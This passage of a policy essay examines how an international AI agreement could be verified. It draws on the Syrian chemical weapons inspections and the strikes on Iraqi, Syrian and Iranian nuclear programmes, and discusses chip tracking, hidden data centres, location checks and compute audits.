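The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rules of the three, since any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member used that right in the convention's first 25 years. According to AP (2026), Syria joined in 2013 to ward off air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised the removal and destruction of the weapons Syria first declared. It then spent eleven years asking about gaps in the declaration, and 19 questions were still open in December 2024, according to OPCW (2024).

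The inspectors therefore knew that something was wrong, but not where the missing weapons were. AP (2026) reports that members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for its repeated use of poison gas, the first such punishment of any member. President Bashar al-Assad kept his remaining weapons anyway, and Russia used its veto to protect him at the Security Council.

After Assad fell, the new government opened the country to inspectors, who had information about more than 100 suspicious sites besides the 26, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 they confirmed a find that Syria's mission to the OPCW put at 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, of types that Assad's forces had used in 2017 and 2013, Syria's state news agency, SANA, reported. In August inspectors watched 42 bombs being destroyed,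 the first destruction of chemical weapons they had verified in Syria since 2014, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

Failures like these are a biased sample. Nobody can count the violations that are still secret, or the governments that kept their promises because they expected inspectors to catch any violation.

### Finding the chips

Atmospheric scientists detected the illegal production of CFC-11 because the gas drifted to their instruments. An AI training run gives off little except heat, so inspectors would have to look for the chips, the buildings that house them, the electricity they use and the people who run them.

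Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide monitoring into three tasks: following new chips from the factory, checking that known chips do nothing forbidden, and finding chips that someone has hidden. They think governments could manage the first two for now, but hidden chips are the weak point. New chips can be followed because very few factories can make advanced ones, and if inspectors cannot tell what a known data centre is doing, they could cut its power as a last resort.

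Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and Epoch had identified the data centres that house only 15 per cent of them, though it had looked only for large data centres.

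The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote part of the group's plan. By Epoch's count, the other 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about an hour. The group says that a secret project with such a small share of the world's chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, an agreement can tolerate some hidden chips only for a limited time.

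The size of a hidden site matters a great deal, as Koopmanschap and Barten show by comparing three sizes:

| Size (in H100s) | Power | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A large cooling plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, but they probably can't find much smaller ones. Electricity records have the same limit. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, whereas millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 H100s.

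The 10,000 figure rests on one public study, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips, or conceivably 100,000. MIRI's draft would require governments to find every cluster larger than 16 chips.

### Checking what the chips do

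*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on tracking chips, with the search for secret data centres as a supplement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check for violations involving thousands of chips running for months. Three rely on people and three are technical, but most of the technical ones are not ready.

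| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start at once, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Staff or intelligence agencies reveal violations | Available now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Location checks | A chip proves roughly where it is | Needs better protection against tampering |
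| Network taps | A device compares the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare a data centre's activity with its records | Needs development and a computer both sides trust |
| Security features inside the chip | The chip records what it does | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a server sends a chip a question and gets the reply after t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

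d = ct / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A cheat can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so several servers in different places can narrow down the region. The weakness is the secret key with which the chip identifies itself. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer from the approved place.

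Inspectors could also audit a data centre's computing time. A centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of that total. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's chip-hours. They could rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results, but only on a computer that both governments trust not to leak secrets. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that the United States coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre to develop such methods.

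Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. But they warn that states will probably be able to get around the hardware methods until researchers have made substantial progress and tested the devices against people trying to defeat them. Until then, verification would depend mostly on site inspections and informers.

If each person who knew about a secret project independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people but only 18 per cent with 20. The Soviet biological weapons programme casts doubt on the assumption of independence, because tens of thousands of people worked on it and the West still had to wait until 1989 for the defector Vladimir Pasechnik. A police state can make it too dangerous for anyone to talk. And if AI takes over more of the research, a secret project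 will need fewer people.

### When training needs fewer chips

Suppose training a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today, about the smallest number that satellites reliably find. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites, the same training in the same time would take about 1,100 chips after two years and 120 after four. Inspectors could still watch known chips but would have far more trouble finding hidden ones.

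Developers can also split a training run between distant sites. Clark (2025), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had cut the data these sites need to exchange a hundredfold. A developer breaking the rules might therefore never need a large building. For this reason, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announces a stricter definition of the clusters that need monitoring.

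Detection may also come too late to be useful, a concern raised in an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. Nuclear weapons can often be detected in time because enriching uranium and building a bomb usually takes months or longer. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run in 28 hours, and someone could then carry the model away on a few disks, leaving only the chips for inspectors to find.

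Politics may make some AI impossible to monitor. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. This is discouraging for the understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI.

### What bombing achieved

Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but do not say what should follow it. MIRI's draft provides for force as a last resort. States have used force against suspected nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

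On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, concluded in her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a determined secret programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. Defenders of the strike answer that Saddam already wanted a bomb and that the reactor would have given him a quicker way to get one. It is uncertain whether the reactor would have been quicker, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it.

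The strike on Syria went better for Israel. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. American officials said it was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate. Nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Assad not to respond. But Syria had relied on foreign help for a single building, and civil war broke out four years later. A country with its own nuclear industry would have found it easier to start again.

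Iran has such an industry. Until June 2025 IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. This chronology comes from what the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026.

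By the time of that report, Israel and the United States had attacked Iran again, in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If Iran enriched it to the roughly 90 per cent that bombs need, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure. The agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. On 12 June 2025, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*).

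The bombing may still have held Iran back. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June he described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan. The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium, but it cannot rule that out. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Iran says it will not let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and its conditions are met.

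Bombing has also obstructed inspectors in Syria. Israeli air strikes on Damascus in July 2025 hit a building where OPCW teams had held meetings and forced them to postpone a visit, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. OPCW (2025) reports that another country had bombed some of the sites its teams still had to examine.

A government considering a strike therefore has to weigh the delay it would gain against the risk of making its opponent more determined and knowing less about what that opponent is doing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state will try to build a bomb, and that inspectors would catch nine attempts in ten early enough for others to stop them. The chance that the state gets a bomb is then 2 per cent. If a strike raises the chance of an attempt to 50 per cent, and outsiders without inspectors would catch only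 four attempts in ten in time, the chance that it gets a bomb rises to 30 per cent. The strike might still be worthwhile if it delayed the bomb for long enough to reach an agreement.

A delay would probably be worth less against AI. If training kept getting more efficient, a state that lost a data centre could soon do the same work with far fewer chips, and it would have learned to hide them. Bombing a data centre also does not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere.

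### Threats against a nuclear power

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. During border clashes with China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Soviet diplomats sounded out American officials about a possible attack on Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union did not attack. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because a war could have killed vast numbers of people in and around Seoul.

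The threat of force, like deterrence by sabotage, is least believable against the United States and China, the two countries closest to building superintelligence. Both have nuclear weapons, and shutting down a large country's AI industry would probably take repeated strikes. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting an invasion, and damaging some aircraft is much easier than stopping an AI industry.

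Threats have sometimes worked against weaker states. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered most of its declared arsenal under the threat of American air strikes, although Assad secretly kept some weapons. Iraq lost its nuclear programme after 1991, and American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that Iraq had not restarted it. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq and sanctions penalised it for resisting them, whereas it had faced neither inspections of that kind nor sanctions after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

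Threats are more likely to provoke a government that expects to be attacked whether or not it complies. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. It accuses Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, and The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings within 18 months. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Grossi had to tell Tehran that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

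An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, because a register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. To reassure states, MIRI's draft requires any member that uses force to say what would make it stop. Whether governments believed such a promise would depend partly on what happened to Iran. It was admitting inspectors almost daily when the bombing began, although the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations the day before.
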